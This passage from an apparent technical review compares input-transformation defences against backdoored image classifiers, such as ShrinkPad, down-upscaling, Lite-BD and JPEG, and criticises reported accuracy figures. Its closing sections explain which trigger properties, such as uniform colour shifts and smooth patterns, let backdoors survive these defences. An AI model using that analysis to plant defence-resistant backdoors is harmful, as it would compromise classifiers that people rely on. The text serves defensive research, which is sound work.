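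The paper claims only that a policy found this way should handle other attacks of the same kinds. It excludes triggers that are ordinary objects, such as a pair of glasses, and proposes repeating the search when a new kind of attack appears. That is a sensible way to maintain a defence, but the user has to know about the new attack and have an example of it. If a policy fails on held-back attacks and the search is repeated with them included, the new policy also needs testing on attacks not used in either search.

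The all-to-all results also contain a discrepancy. One table in the DeepSweep paper gives a clean accuracy of 67.0% for the chosen three-transformation policy and 76.5% for all six transformations, but the comparison with other defences uses 76.5%. With 67.0%, DeepSweep's average clean accuracy would be 81.9%.

### Shrinking and enlarging

In a smaller screening, Miah and Bi found that a different transformation worked best. They tested ten operations, most paired with a step that undoes the damage, against BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SIG and BppAttack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The operations included blurring and sharpening, adding and removing noise, rotating by 15° and back, JPEG at quality 50, median filtering and colour changes. Down-upscaling, which halved the resolution and enlarged the image again by bilinear interpolation, reduced ASR most on average, and blurring followed by sharpening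 came second.

This ranking is a rough guide because it is based on 100 images and one strength setting for each operation. A stronger blur or a coarser JPEG setting might have changed the order. Neither Flip nor ShrinkPad was among the ten operations.

Down-upscaling blurs the image but, unlike ShrinkPad, doesn't move the trigger. Halving the resolution replaces each 2×2 block with its average. An alternating black-and-white 3×3 square in the corner turns mid-grey where a whole block falls inside it, while a solid white square stays white there. Averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels multiplies the amplitude of a wave with a frequency of f cycles per pixel by cos(πf). A pattern that alternates every pixel disappears, while waves 4, 8 and 16 pixels long keep 71%, 92% and 98% of their amplitude. Enlarging the image then returns what is left to its original position and size.

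Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) got much worse results from the same idea, which they call down-upsampling. In *TrojanZoo*, their platform for testing backdoor attacks and defences, they tried it against eight attacks, with ten backdoored networks for each. It lowered ASR by 2.2 points for BadNets and by 0.2 to 5.4 points for five of the others, from starting values of 93% to 100%. Clean accuracy fell by 4.0 to 4.9 points from about 95%.

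It worked against two attacks. The first places its trigger at random positions during training so that moving the trigger at test time wouldn't stop the attack, and its attack success rate (ASR) fell by 67.8 points. The second adds a module to the network that responds only to an exact copy of the trigger, and its ASR fell by 89.9 points.

The two groups used different triggers and training procedures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The strength of the transformation may explain part of the gap. CIFAR-10 networks usually lose far more than five points of accuracy when their input drops to half resolution, which suggests that Pang and colleagues shrank their images only a little. If so, the change was too small to destroy either the triggers or the objects.

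### Lite-BD's two stages

Miah and Bi's defence, Lite-BD, is based on down-upscaling and needs only the classifier's output labels. Stage 1 shrinks the image by a random factor, then enlarges it with a ready-made super-resolution network, which is trained to turn small images into sharp large ones. If the classifier's label changes, Lite-BD keeps the new label, on the assumption that the resizing disabled a trigger.

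If the label stays the same, the image goes on to stage 2. Lite-BD splits the image's frequencies into bands, from lowest to highest. For each band, it makes a copy of the image with that band removed and classifies the copy. If any copy gets a different label, Lite-BD uses that copy. If several do, it uses the one missing the highest band, because that copy looks most like the original. If no label changes, it treats the image as trigger-free and returns the original.

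The table shows poisoned accuracy, then ASR, both in percent, for each stage alone and for both together, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per attack.

| Attack | Stage 1 only | Stage 2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.9 / 4.0 | 4.0 / 98.2 | 92.1 / 1.7 |
| Blended | 84.1 / 3.8 | 14.2 / 84.2 | 84.5 / 1.4 |
| WaNet | 87.8 / 6.6 | 3.9 / 98.2 | 89.3 / 4.3 |
| BppAttack | 90.7 / 2.4 | 3.5 / 98.7 | 90.7 / 1.2 |
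| SIG | 4.4 / 95.3 | 63.2 / 3.2 | 48.4 / 22.6 |
| LF | 7.5 / 94.4 | 68.9 / 21.1 | 74.8 / 11.1 |

Stage 1 fails against SIG's stripes and LF's smooth pattern because both vary slowly enough to survive the shrinking. The super-resolution network then enlarges them with the rest of the image because it cannot distinguish a gentle stripe from real content. SIG's ASR of 95.3% after stage 1 suggests that its stripes vary slowly relative to the pixels of the shrunken image. Miah and Bi describe the stripes as high-frequency, but shrinking would have erased a high-frequency pattern. Removing one band of frequencies works better against the stripes because a regular stripe pattern has nearly all its energy in a narrow band.

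BppAttack depends on tiny colour steps, which averaging smooths over. The BadNets trigger was a 6×6 patch, and shrinking the image would remove any fine detail inside such a patch. Miah and Bi add that the super-resolution network redraws edges to look like those in natural photographs, so it is unlikely to restore a pattern that was absent from its training data.

The WaNet result is more surprising, because a gentle warp should survive a low-pass operation and largely did survive JPEG in Li, Chen and Chen's tests. Perhaps the classifier had learned to respond to fine traces that the warp leaves along edges, and redrawing the edges removes them, but no experiment has tested this.

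Combining the stages helped in most cases, but not for SIG. Stage 2 alone reduced its ASR to 3.2%, but adding stage 1 before it raised the ASR to 22.6%, probably because the enlarging step distorts the stripes and spreads them over more than one band. In the main experiments, the same two-stage defence left ASR at 35.6% for SIG and 1.6% for LF, so results for these two triggers vary noticeably between runs.

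Those main experiments covered ten attacks on three datasets. The table gives average clean accuracy, poisoned accuracy and ASR, in that order, as percentages. The two versions of Lite-BD differ only in their super-resolution network, Real-ESRGAN or SwinIR. ZIP and SampDetox rebuild the image with diffusion models.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean and ASR only) | 93.3 / – / 99.9 | 93.7 / – / 99.9 | 93.3 / – / 87.6 |
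| Lite-BD, Real-ESRGAN | 88.2 / 82.1 / 7.2 | 73.4 / 64.2 / 11.3 | 82.6 / 68.0 / 20.0 |
| Lite-BD, SwinIR | 86.3 / 73.6 / 8.3 | 79.3 / 59.9 / 17.5 | 90.6 / 62.3 / 27.7 |
| ZIP | 87.9 / 51.2 / 40.4 | 86.7 / 56.8 / 36.9 | 92.9 / 70.3 / 38.0 |
| SampDetox | 77.9 / 49.8 / 29.4 | 84.3 / 71.3 / 23.3 | 87.5 / 78.3 / 24.2 |

Lite-BD clearly performs best on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets it has the lowest ASR of the four, but SampDetox recovers the true label more often, and the Real-ESRGAN version of Lite-BD loses about 20 points of clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. The diffusion models had the advantage of being trained on the test datasets, while the super-resolution networks were trained on unrelated images. Lite-BD nearly eliminated BadNets on CIFAR-10, but with the same super-resolution network BadNets kept an ASR of 54.4% on GTSRB. Lite-BD is much faster, however, taking 0.05 seconds per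 CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.7 for ZIP and 6.2 for SampDetox.

### Reading a changed label without knowing the true one

Lite-BD treats any change of label as a sign that it has removed a trigger. But a clean picture of a cat can also be classified as a dog when it loses detail. Lite-BD has no access to the true label, so it can't distinguish this case from a removed trigger and would replace the correct label with the wrong one.

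Stage 2 makes this more likely, since every clean image that comes through stage 1 unchanged then faces one further test for each frequency band. A correctly classified clean image keeps its label only if it passes all of them. If stage 1 changes the label with probability p and each of n bands changes it with probability q, independently, the share that keep it is

(1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

With p = 5%, q = 1% and n = 8, this is 87.7%, so the eight filters together cause more errors than stage 1, even though each causes few. The true loss would be smaller because the same difficult images tend to fail several tests.

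The CIFAR-10 results show signs of this effect. With Real-ESRGAN, Lite-BD classified 91.1% of images with the BadNets trigger correctly but only 86.5% of clean ones. A possible explanation is that triggered images usually change label in stage 1 and stop there, while clean images usually go on to stage 2. This is an inference, because Miah and Bi don't report clean accuracy for each stage. Changing a label can also correct a mistake. Clean accuracy rose from 86.6% to 88.8% on the SIG network, where it had started unusually low.

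### Voting and disagreement

Lite-BD lets a single altered copy overrule the original image, whereas majority voting requires the altered copies to agree. Sarkar, Alkindi and Maniatakos proposed majority voting against backdoors in 2020. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes their method as a wrapper around the network that makes several randomly perturbed copies of the image, classifies each, and returns the most common label.

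Voting over randomly transformed copies of an image lowers the ASR if the trigger fails in most copies and raises it if the trigger works in most. In Li and colleagues' tests on VGG-19, the label-consistent attack had an ASR of 19.8% under ShrinkPad-3 and 67.1% under ShrinkPad-2. If the trigger worked independently and with the same probability in each copy, a vote over 11 copies would lower the first figure to about 1% and raise the second to about 88%. Both changes would be smaller in practice because real images differ in how easily they set off the backdoor. Voting does nothing for a fixed transformation such as Flip, because every copy would be identical.

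The choice of random change therefore matters more than the vote. Li and colleagues' tests showed that random noise works poorly against high-contrast patches. Randomised smoothing, which averages the network's predictions over noisy copies of an image, lowered ASR by half a percentage point or less for seven of the eight attacks Pang and colleagues tested. *FaceHack* (2020) applied the voting method to face recognition systems whose backdoor triggers were facial expressions or photo filters. Voting suppressed the backdoor in at most 20% of cases for arched eyebrows and a slightly open mouth. It suppressed the backdoor every time for a filter that makes faces look younger, but clean accuracy fell from 94% to 54%.

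Disagreement between copies can also serve only as a warning. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed TeCo, which damages an image in 15 ways, such as noise and blur, at five increasing strengths. For each kind of damage, it records the strength at which the label first changes, or 6 if it never does, and then takes the standard deviation of the 15 numbers. A high value suggests a trigger, because clean images tend to fail at similar strengths for every kind of damage, while triggered images resist some kinds and fail early under others. Across seven attacks and five datasets, a triggered image scored higher than a clean one about 94% of the time. With one fixed threshold for every case, TeCo judged 79% of images correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. Even with the threshold tuned to each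 attack, it flagged 12% of clean CIFAR-10 images on one of the networks. It can also need 75 extra queries per image. Because it doesn't supply a corrected label, it suits a system that can refuse an image or pass it to a person.

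## How much accuracy do the transformations cost on small and large images?

Published measurements of how much ShrinkPad reduces accuracy vary widely. Li and colleagues found that ShrinkPad-4 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 to 4.3 points. When Miah and Bi ran ShrinkPad as a baseline for Lite-BD, average clean accuracy on the same dataset fell from 93.3% to 69.6%. It fell to 28.1% on Fashion-MNIST and to 8.2% on GTSRB, where random guessing among the 43 sign classes would score 2.3%.

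Qiu and colleagues also included ShrinkPad-4 in their comparison for DeepSweep, and Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE*, tested ShrinkPad against seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows each group's results in percent, averaged over its attacks. The ASR figures are not comparable between rows, because the groups tested different attacks.

| Study | Dataset | Image size | Transformation | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR after |
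|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | ShrinkPad-4 | 92.5 | 89.2 | 2.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | ShrinkPad | 91.9 | 85.6 | 26.7 |
| Qiu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | ShrinkPad-4 | 87.6 | 77.0 | 58.5 |
| Miah and Bi | CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | ShrinkPad | 93.3 | 69.6 | 39.0 |
| Miah and Bi | Fashion-MNIST | 28×28 | ShrinkPad | 93.7 | 28.1 | 45.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | GTSRB | small, rescaled | ShrinkPad-4 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 8.0 |
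| Miah and Bi | GTSRB | small, rescaled | ShrinkPad | 93.3 | 8.2 | 17.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageNet, 50 classes | 224×224 | ShrinkPad | 67.5 | 63.8 | 33.0 |

The two GTSRB rows are the hardest to reconcile, since one group lost 1.5 points and the other lost 85.

### What could explain the gap?

Chance can't explain why Miah and Bi measured larger losses than Chen and colleagues. Miah and Bi don't state how many images their main comparison used, but even with only 100 images per network, the typical error on an accuracy near 70% would be about five points. All ten of their CIFAR-10 networks lost between 12 and 39 points. The type of network doesn't explain the difference either, because Chen and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and lost about six points.

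The amount of shrinking is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues found almost the same clean accuracy for every shrink size k from 1 to 4, so a difference within that range wouldn't matter, but a much larger k would. Chen and colleagues found that clean accuracy and ASR both fell as they increased the padding on a BadNets network. Miah and Bi don't report their shrink size, which is easy to set wrong because the BackdoorBox toolbox describes its size setting in two incompatible ways.

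A very large shrink doesn't fit all of their results, though. Their 6×6 BadNets patch still had an ASR of 49.5% under ShrinkPad, but heavy shrinking with random padding should have moved even a patch that large well away from its corner in most placements. The high ASR would make sense if the networks classified the altered images so poorly that they often defaulted to the target label. Something similar seems to have happened with the BppAttack network on Fashion-MNIST, which had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 7.0%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

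The second possible explanation is training. Li and colleagues report that they randomly cropped their training images. With the usual black padding, this leaves black strips along one or two sides of most images. The strips cover about 13% of the picture on average and at most 23%, the same share that ShrinkPad-4 leaves black. Their networks had therefore learned to ignore such black frames. A network trained without these crops would first be given black-framed images when the defence was switched on. Miah and Bi don't say how they augmented their training images.

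Chen and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence that training on transformed images removes much of the accuracy loss. One of their seven attacks, PhysicalBA, is the BadNets variant for which Li and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and padded all the training images, including clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the PhysicalBA network lost 3.7 points of accuracy under ShrinkPad, while the other six lost 6.3 to 7.1. On the ImageNet subset, it lost nothing (71.6% before, 71.8% after), while five of the others lost 4.0 to 7.7. The sixth, trained on images that the attacker had rotated, gained 2.6 points. This interpretation assumes that Chen and colleagues followed Li and colleagues' training protocol.

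In Qiu and colleagues' results, too, the loss depends heavily on the network. The same ShrinkPad-4 transformation lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on two of their CIFAR-10 networks and by 25 points on another.

Neither explanation fits Fashion-MNIST well. Its pictures show clothes on a black background, so a black frame adds no edge that the network hasn't seen, and a shirt shrunk by an eighth is still recognisable. A loss of 65 points suggests that something else was wrong. The program may have padded the images after normalising them (shifting the pixel values so that their average is zero). Zero would then stand for grey, and the defence would draw a grey frame around a picture with a black background. This is a guess, and nothing in Miah and Bi's account confirms it.

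Miah and Bi blame ShrinkPad's "reliance on padding", but Li and colleagues also padded and lost about three points. A loss of three to six points on CIFAR-10 is the most credible estimate for a correctly configured ShrinkPad on a network trained with ordinary cropping. A misconfigured baseline is less likely in *REFINE* because Yiming Li, the first author of the 2020 paper, is also one of its authors. Miah and Bi's column is a useful warning about applying the defence to a network with an unknown training history, but it is a poor baseline and probably exaggerates Lite-BD's advantage over ShrinkPad.

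Poisoned accuracy under ShrinkPad averaged 36.0% on CIFAR-10, 20.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 5.6% on GTSRB. On GTSRB, the attack success rate fell from 87.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the classifier had stopped recognising signs.

### JPEG, blurring and colour changes on 32-pixel images

The most systematic figures for the other simple transformations come from *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), in which Xu, Yang and colleagues proposed an attack called GCB. The attack changes a few training labels but no training images. A generative network later adds the trigger to the image as a natural variation, usually in colour. To show that GCB withstands simple defences, they applied five transformations to the test images and measured clean accuracy and ASR for GCB and nine earlier attacks.

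The settings were JPEG at quality 75, Gaussian blur with a three-pixel kernel, a random colour shift of up to 0.1 in either direction, colour depth reduced to five bits (32 levels instead of 256), and a random affine transformation, which combines operations such as rotating, scaling and shifting. The table gives clean accuracy, then ASR, on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Transformation | Average of ten attacks | BadNets | BppAttack | WaNet | GCB |
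|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 / 84.8 | 93.2 / 73.8 | 91.9 / 76.4 | 91.1 / 72.0 | 92.6 / 100 |
| JPEG | 76.4 / 54.2 | 79.1 / 50.8 | 81.7 / 2.0 | 60.4 / 50.6 | 77.6 / 100 |
| Blur | 37.8 / 35.5 | 39.9 / 3.3 | 47.1 / 2.0 | 17.9 / 58.7 | 40.7 / 100 |
| Colour shift | 84.3 / 78.3 | 81.9 / 53.1 | 84.9 / 78.9 | 84.6 / 60.0 | 84.4 / 98.4 |
| Five-bit colour | 79.9 / 69.2 | 85.4 / 40.7 | 41.7 / 74.8 | 83.1 / 1.2 | 84.9 / 100 |
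| Affine | 84.8 / 71.2 | 79.7 / 49.8 | 88.6 / 84.3 | 88.0 / 19.8 | 84.2 / 100 |

These transformations lose too much accuracy for the protection they give. JPEG lowered clean accuracy by 16 points on average and still left more than half of the triggered images classified as the target label. Blurring disabled the BadNets patch, as expected from the arithmetic for a small, sharply alternating pattern, but the classifier then misclassified six in ten clean images. Xu and colleagues write that clean accuracy dropped by more than 10 points in all cases, but their figures for GCB show drops of about eight points for the two colour changes and the affine transformation.

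In their checkerboard experiments, Yang and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 88% on CIFAR-10 after a 5×5 mean filter, which is stronger than any three-pixel blur. If blurring only the test images lowers accuracy by more than 50 points, the suspicion that they also filtered the training images looks well founded.

The five-bit defence reduces the number of colour levels, as BppAttack's trigger does. Clean accuracy on the BppAttack network fell from 91.9% to 41.7%, far more than on the others, perhaps because the defence put something like the trigger on every clean picture. This explanation is uncertain, because the same network type on CIFAR-100 lost only 1.4 points.

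CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into 100 classes instead of ten. JPEG compression lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 15.5 points from 68.5%, removing nearly a quarter of the correct answers, compared with about a sixth on CIFAR-10. The blurring results on CIFAR-100 fall into two groups that are unlikely to come from the same setting. Five networks lost less than one point of accuracy, while the other four ended with accuracy between 2.0% and 25.3%. In most cases in the first group, blurring also barely changed ASR (for Blended it fell from 91.5% to 90.1%), which suggests that the filter was much weaker in those runs. The CIFAR-10 figures are more consistent and a better guide.

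Xu and colleagues also ran their attack on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, but they report results for the transformations only on the two CIFAR datasets. Their table therefore shows the accuracy loss only for 32×32 images.

### Why image size should matter

ShrinkPad-4 shrinks every image by four pixels in height and width, so its black padding covers 23% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 3.5% of a 224-pixel one.

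JPEG and blurring also work on a fixed number of pixels. A 32×32 CIFAR-10 image contains only 16 of JPEG's 8×8 brightness blocks, and the usual halving of colour resolution leaves four blocks for each colour channel. A single brightness block may hold a frog's whole head. A 224×224 image has 784 brightness blocks, so the same head would be spread over dozens of them, and JPEG's rounding would mostly affect the texture of the skin. A blur that removes waves up to four pixels long removes detail finer than an eighth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, but only detail finer than one fifty-sixth of the width of the larger image.

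A fixed transformation should therefore cost less on large images, but it should also do less to a trigger that has grown with the image. Chen and colleagues used a 3×3 patch on CIFAR-10 and a 20×20 patch on ImageNet, about 9% of the width in both cases. If a patch w pixels wide moves d pixels both sideways and vertically, the share of its area that still overlaps its old position is

(1 − d/w)²

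for d up to w, and zero beyond that. Moving the small patch by two pixels leaves an overlap of 11%. Getting the same overlap for the 20-pixel patch takes a shift of about 13 pixels, and ShrinkPad-4 can't move it more than four, which leaves at least 64%. To match the relative change that ShrinkPad-4 makes on CIFAR-10, a user would have to shrink a 224-pixel image by 28 pixels.

The overlap is only a crude measure, because a network may also depend on fine detail inside the patch. If the 20×20 patch is the small one enlarged, with each original pixel now a block of about seven by seven, a slight shift or mild blur changes the pattern little, but if every pixel has its own random value, a shift of one pixel scrambles it. So the transformation has to grow with the finest detail that the backdoor relies on, and that detail doesn't necessarily grow with the image. The JPEG results fit this, since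 the one-pixel checkerboard failed at both sizes, while the TrojanNN trigger, whose detail had presumably grown with the image, survived much better at the larger one.

### What the tests on larger images found

Qiu and colleagues' tests on the PubFig photographs are the most favourable to the defence. The tests used a VGG-16, which normally takes 224-pixel images. ShrinkPad-4 lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.5 points and disabled the square trigger, but not the watermark. The square must have depended on its exact position or on fine detail, because four pixels is a very small shift on an image of that size.

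Chen and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy. The table lists their results for each attack, with clean accuracy before and after ShrinkPad and ASR after it, all in percent. Blended uses the Hello Kitty picture at 10% strength, BATT uses a rotation of the whole image as its trigger, and Adaptive-Patch is designed to keep poisoned and clean images from separating inside the network.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 32×32 | ImageNet subset, 224×224 |
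|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.2 / 84.5 / 13.4 | 65.4 / 61.4 / 2.7 |
| Blended | 91.0 / 84.0 / 5.9 | 66.2 / 59.8 / 24.5 |
| WaNet | 91.2 / 84.5 / 34.8 | 67.1 / 59.4 / 40.1 |
| PhysicalBA | 93.8 / 90.1 / 13.7 | 71.6 / 71.8 / 56.7 |
| BATT | 92.5 / 86.1 / 100 | 67.8 / 70.4 / 100 |
| Label-consistent | 92.1 / 85.9 / 9.6 | 67.4 / 61.5 / 0.9 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 91.3 / 84.4 / 9.3 | 66.8 / 62.4 / 6.4 |

Excluding PhysicalBA and BATT, whose networks were trained on transformed images, the transformations reduced accuracy by an average of 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.6 on ImageNet. But the ImageNet networks were less accurate to begin with, so they lost a larger share of their original accuracy, 8.5% compared with 7.4% on CIFAR-10. This comparison shows no clear advantage for larger images.

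The likely reason is that Chen and colleagues shrank the large images by more than four pixels. A change of under 2% in size is unlikely to lower a network's accuracy by four to eight points, and a four-pixel shift would probably have left the 20×20 patch with an ASR above 2.7%. If so, the comparison shows roughly what happens when the defence scales with image size, which is the fairer test against triggers that also scale.

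Chen and colleagues also trained their networks on only 500 images per class, or 25,000 in all, and the networks classified about two-thirds of the test images correctly before any transformation. A network trained on the full ImageNet, which has far more variation in size and position, might lose less accuracy.

Defences that redraw the image also vary in whether they lose more accuracy on small or large images. In the same tests, the diffusion-based ZIP lost an average of 10.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on ImageNet. BDMAE, which hides parts of the image and fills them in with an autoencoder, lost 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on ImageNet.

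### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Chen and colleagues argue that any defence of this kind involves a conflict between accuracy and protection, because the user doesn't know which features of an image belong to the trigger. The transformation therefore has to change all of them, including the ones that identify the object. They examined the features that a backdoored network computes for clean and triggered images of the same class. As they increased the padding in ShrinkPad, or the share of the image that BDMAE hides, the features of the triggered images moved further from their original positions, and so did the centre of the clean images' features. Miah and Bi saw the same conflict in Lite-BD, where shrinking the image further lowered both ASR and poisoned accuracy.

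They also offer a theorem. Let F(x) be the list of probabilities that the network assigns to its K labels, and let x̃ be the transformed version of x. Then

E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖₂ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

The left side is the average change in the network's output. On the right, μ and μ̃ are the distributions of the network's internal features before and after the transformation. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between them, which is the smallest average distance the points of one must move to turn it into the other. The factor α is the largest ratio between the probability density of x̃ given x and its overall density. For triggered images, the inequality means that a defence that hardly moves the features can't change the output much. Chen and colleagues conclude that a defence must move the features a long way to work, and that doing so damages ordinary accuracy.

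The first half of that argument is sound in outline, but the theorem supports it only weakly. Two lists of probabilities can never differ by more than √2 (about 1.41), so the bound is informative only below that value. With ten labels and the smallest possible α, which is 1, this requires a Wasserstein distance under 0.22. For a fixed transformation such as a flip or a blur, x determines x̃, so α has no finite limit and the inequality gives no information.

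The theorem doesn't imply the second half. A defense has to move triggered images and leave clean images in place, and nothing in the inequality links the two. Flip is a counterexample, since it disabled BadNets in Li and colleagues' tests and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. A user who strengthens one transformation without knowing the trigger does face this conflict. How severe it is depends on which changes the network has already learned to ignore, and training can alter that.

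### Training the lost accuracy back

If most of the accuracy loss occurs because the network has never seen transformed images, training on them should reduce it. Xu and colleagues report that clean accuracy was higher when they transformed images during training than when they transformed only the test images. It rose from 77.6% to 93.0% for JPEG, from 84.4% to 92.1% for the colour shift, from 84.9% to 92.3% for five-bit colour and from 84.2% to 91.8% for the affine transformation. Their table doesn't make clear whether they also transformed the test images in the training runs, so a defender may recover less accuracy than these figures suggest.

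DeepSweep's fine-tuning stage is cleaner evidence, since it recovered between 16 and 44 points of clean accuracy under the chain of six transformations.

Regaining accuracy this way doesn't restore protection. GCB kept an ASR of at least 97.6% in all of Xu and colleagues' training runs. The images also have to be clean, because training on a transformed poisoned set would teach the network to respond to a moved trigger.

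Fine-tuning needs labeled images, though the network's own predictions can serve as the labels, and it can't be done without access to the network's weights. In *REFINE*, Chen and colleagues try to get around this by leaving the weights unchanged and training a second network to redraw each image before it reaches the classifier. The second network is trained so that the classifier gives a deliberately wrong label, set by a fixed shuffle of the labels, and a last step undoes the shuffle. For example, the classifier might label a redrawn truck "frog", which the last step translates back to "truck". The redrawing can be drastic because the result doesn't have to look like a truck.

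On CIFAR-10, combining the shuffle with the redrawing network reduced clean accuracy by less than three points in every case and brought ASR below 2%. With the redrawing network alone, the BadNets backdoor still had an ASR of 70.8%. Chen and colleagues state that accuracy improves on ImageNet, but in their table it fell for four of the seven attacks, by up to 4.5 points.

The loss of accuracy depends on how much data is available. With the full CIFAR-10 dataset, without labels, the BadNets network's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.2%. With a fifth of the dataset, it fell to 83.9%, a loss of 8.4 points, which is more than ShrinkPad caused in the same study.

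Training the redrawing network also requires the classifier's internal gradients. For users who can only send queries, Chen and colleagues first trained a copy of the classifier to reproduce its confidence scores on unlabelled images, then trained the redrawing network against the copy. With the redrawing network in front of the original classifier, clean accuracy was between 87.4% and 89.8% and ASR was under 4%.

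The copy on its own did better than that in most cases. Its clean accuracy was within 1.4 points of the original's, and its ASR was 4.3% or lower for six of the seven attacks, because the unlabelled images contained no triggers for it to learn. The exception was WaNet, whose backdoor passed into the copy with an ASR of 99.8%. A user with enough images to train a preprocessor might therefore be better off using the copy, if they can rule out a trigger like WaNet's.

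## Which triggers survive, and what if the attacker plans for the transformation?

Some triggers keep working after a flip, a shrink or a blur even when the attacker did nothing to prepare for it. The four-corner patch under flipping is one case of a more general condition. If S stamps the trigger on an image and T is the defender's transformation, the trigger survives when

T(S(x)) ≈ S(T(x))

The left side is the image the classifier receives. The right side is an altered photograph with an intact trigger, to which a backdoored network assigns the target label. How well a trigger meets the condition depends on the trigger and the transformation.

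### Nine attacks under three defences

In *Color Backdoor* (2023), Jiang, Li and colleagues tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10, including several not discussed above. Refool adds a faint reflection, like one in a photograph taken through a window. Filter applies an Instagram-style photo filter. The L0 and L2 attacks add faint computed perturbations, and the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for every image. The last row is their own attack, which adds the same colour shift to every pixel.

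The defences were DeepSweep (two transformations and five epochs of fine-tuning), ShrinkPad-2 and JPEG at quality 75. The table gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Attack | None | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad-2 | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.2 / 100 | 84.6 / 54.6 | 85.7 / 75.2 | 81.2 / 41.6 |
| Blended | 90.2 / 96.0 | 86.0 / 53.2 | 87.0 / 17.3 | 81.4 / 16.7 |
| Input-aware | 94.4 / 98.8 | 91.6 / 42.0 | 88.1 / 32.7 | 81.7 / 49.7 |
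| WaNet | 91.9 / 96.1 | 90.2 / 45.7 | 87.8 / 57.1 | 84.2 / 13.1 |
| Refool | 88.7 / 92.5 | 82.7 / 86.4 | 85.5 / 93.5 | 81.6 / 44.6 |
| L0 | 87.4 / 77.6 | 84.4 / 19.9 | 83.2 / 43.3 | 80.1 / 35.1 |
| L2 | 90.2 / 99.9 | 85.9 / 15.7 | 86.7 / 12.2 | 84.2 / 9.2 |
| Filter | 89.9 / 99.1 | 83.6 / 85.6 | 85.9 / 92.6 | 83.0 / 23.2 |
| Colour shift | 89.8 / 97.6 | 85.5 / 87.6 | 86.2 / 93.6 | 81.8 / 96.9 |

Only the colour shift kept an ASR above 50% under all three defences. ShrinkPad did not affect the ASR of Refool or Filter, but JPEG cut it by at least half for both.

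Li and colleagues' tests showed that two pixels is a weak setting against corner patches, so the table understates how well ShrinkPad can work against BadNets, which kept 75.2% here. A stronger setting probably wouldn't help much against Refool, Filter or the colour shift, because moving a reflection or a colour cast by two more pixels changes little.

### Five properties that protect a trigger

| Property | Example | Still works after | Weakened or stopped by |
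|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror symmetry | Four-corner patch | Flip | ShrinkPad-4 |
| Spread over the image | Refool, Filter | ShrinkPad-2, DeepSweep | JPEG |
| Smoothness | LF | ShrinkPad, down-upscaling | Removing one frequency band |
| Uniform colour | Colour shift | ShrinkPad-2, JPEG, DeepSweep | Sometimes a random colour shift |
| Meaning | An object, a natural image feature | JPEG, noise; for some also blur and small rotations | No cheap transformation in these tests |

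Symmetry is the narrowest protection, because it works against one transformation only.

Spreading a trigger over the whole image means that a small move can't take it away from the place the network learned, but spread alone isn't enough. The L2 perturbation isn't a compact patch either, and ShrinkPad-2 reduced its ASR to 12.2%. What matters is how fast the pattern changes from pixel to pixel. If a wave repeats every λ pixels and moves d pixels sideways, the correlation between its old and new versions is

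cos(2πd/λ)

After a two-pixel shift, a wave with a 32-pixel wavelength has a correlation of 0.92 with the original, and one with a 16-pixel wavelength 0.71. At 8 pixels the correlation is zero, and at 4 pixels the wave is exactly reversed.

This would explain why two smooth triggers that both survive down-upscaling behave differently under ShrinkPad. In Miah and Bi's tests on CIFAR-10, LF's slowly varying pattern kept an ASR of 96.8%, while SIG's stripes fell to 0.1%. Down-upscaling leaves the stripes in place, but ShrinkPad moves them out of alignment. The ShrinkPad figures need caution because Miah and Bi's version lost a lot of clean accuracy, but a badly configured ShrinkPad would more likely exaggerate the damage to LF than hide it.

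Uniform colour is the clearest case of the condition. Shrinking and blurring both replace a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. If every pixel value pᵢ has been raised by the same amount t, then

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ + t) = Σ wᵢpᵢ + t

so the shift comes through unchanged. JPEG hardly touches it either. A constant shift of t alters only the coefficient for average brightness, F(0, 0), by 8t. The standard table's entry for that coefficient is 16 at quality 50, so rounding moves a block's average by at most one grey level. ShrinkPad's black frame has no shift, but everything inside it does. (The argument is exact for red, green and blue values. Jiang and colleagues report their main results for LUV, a colour space that separates lightness from colour, where it holds approximately.)

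Jiang and colleagues also tried to defend against their own trigger by applying a random colour shift to every incoming image. Over 50 runs, ASR fell sharply in some and stayed high in others, because the random shift helped only when its direction was opposite to the trigger's. Randomly changing hue and saturation during training did little, leaving ASR between 81.6% and 96.8% on CIFAR-10.

*Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack on face classifiers that predict age, gender and ethnicity. The trigger is a non-uniform mask of coarse colour and brightness offsets. A shift of a few pixels, a blur, JPEG compression and a brightness change each reduced the attack's success by at most 2.1%. The paper concludes that mild randomisation is unlikely to stop the attack, but it tested only fixed versions of these changes, not stronger random ones.

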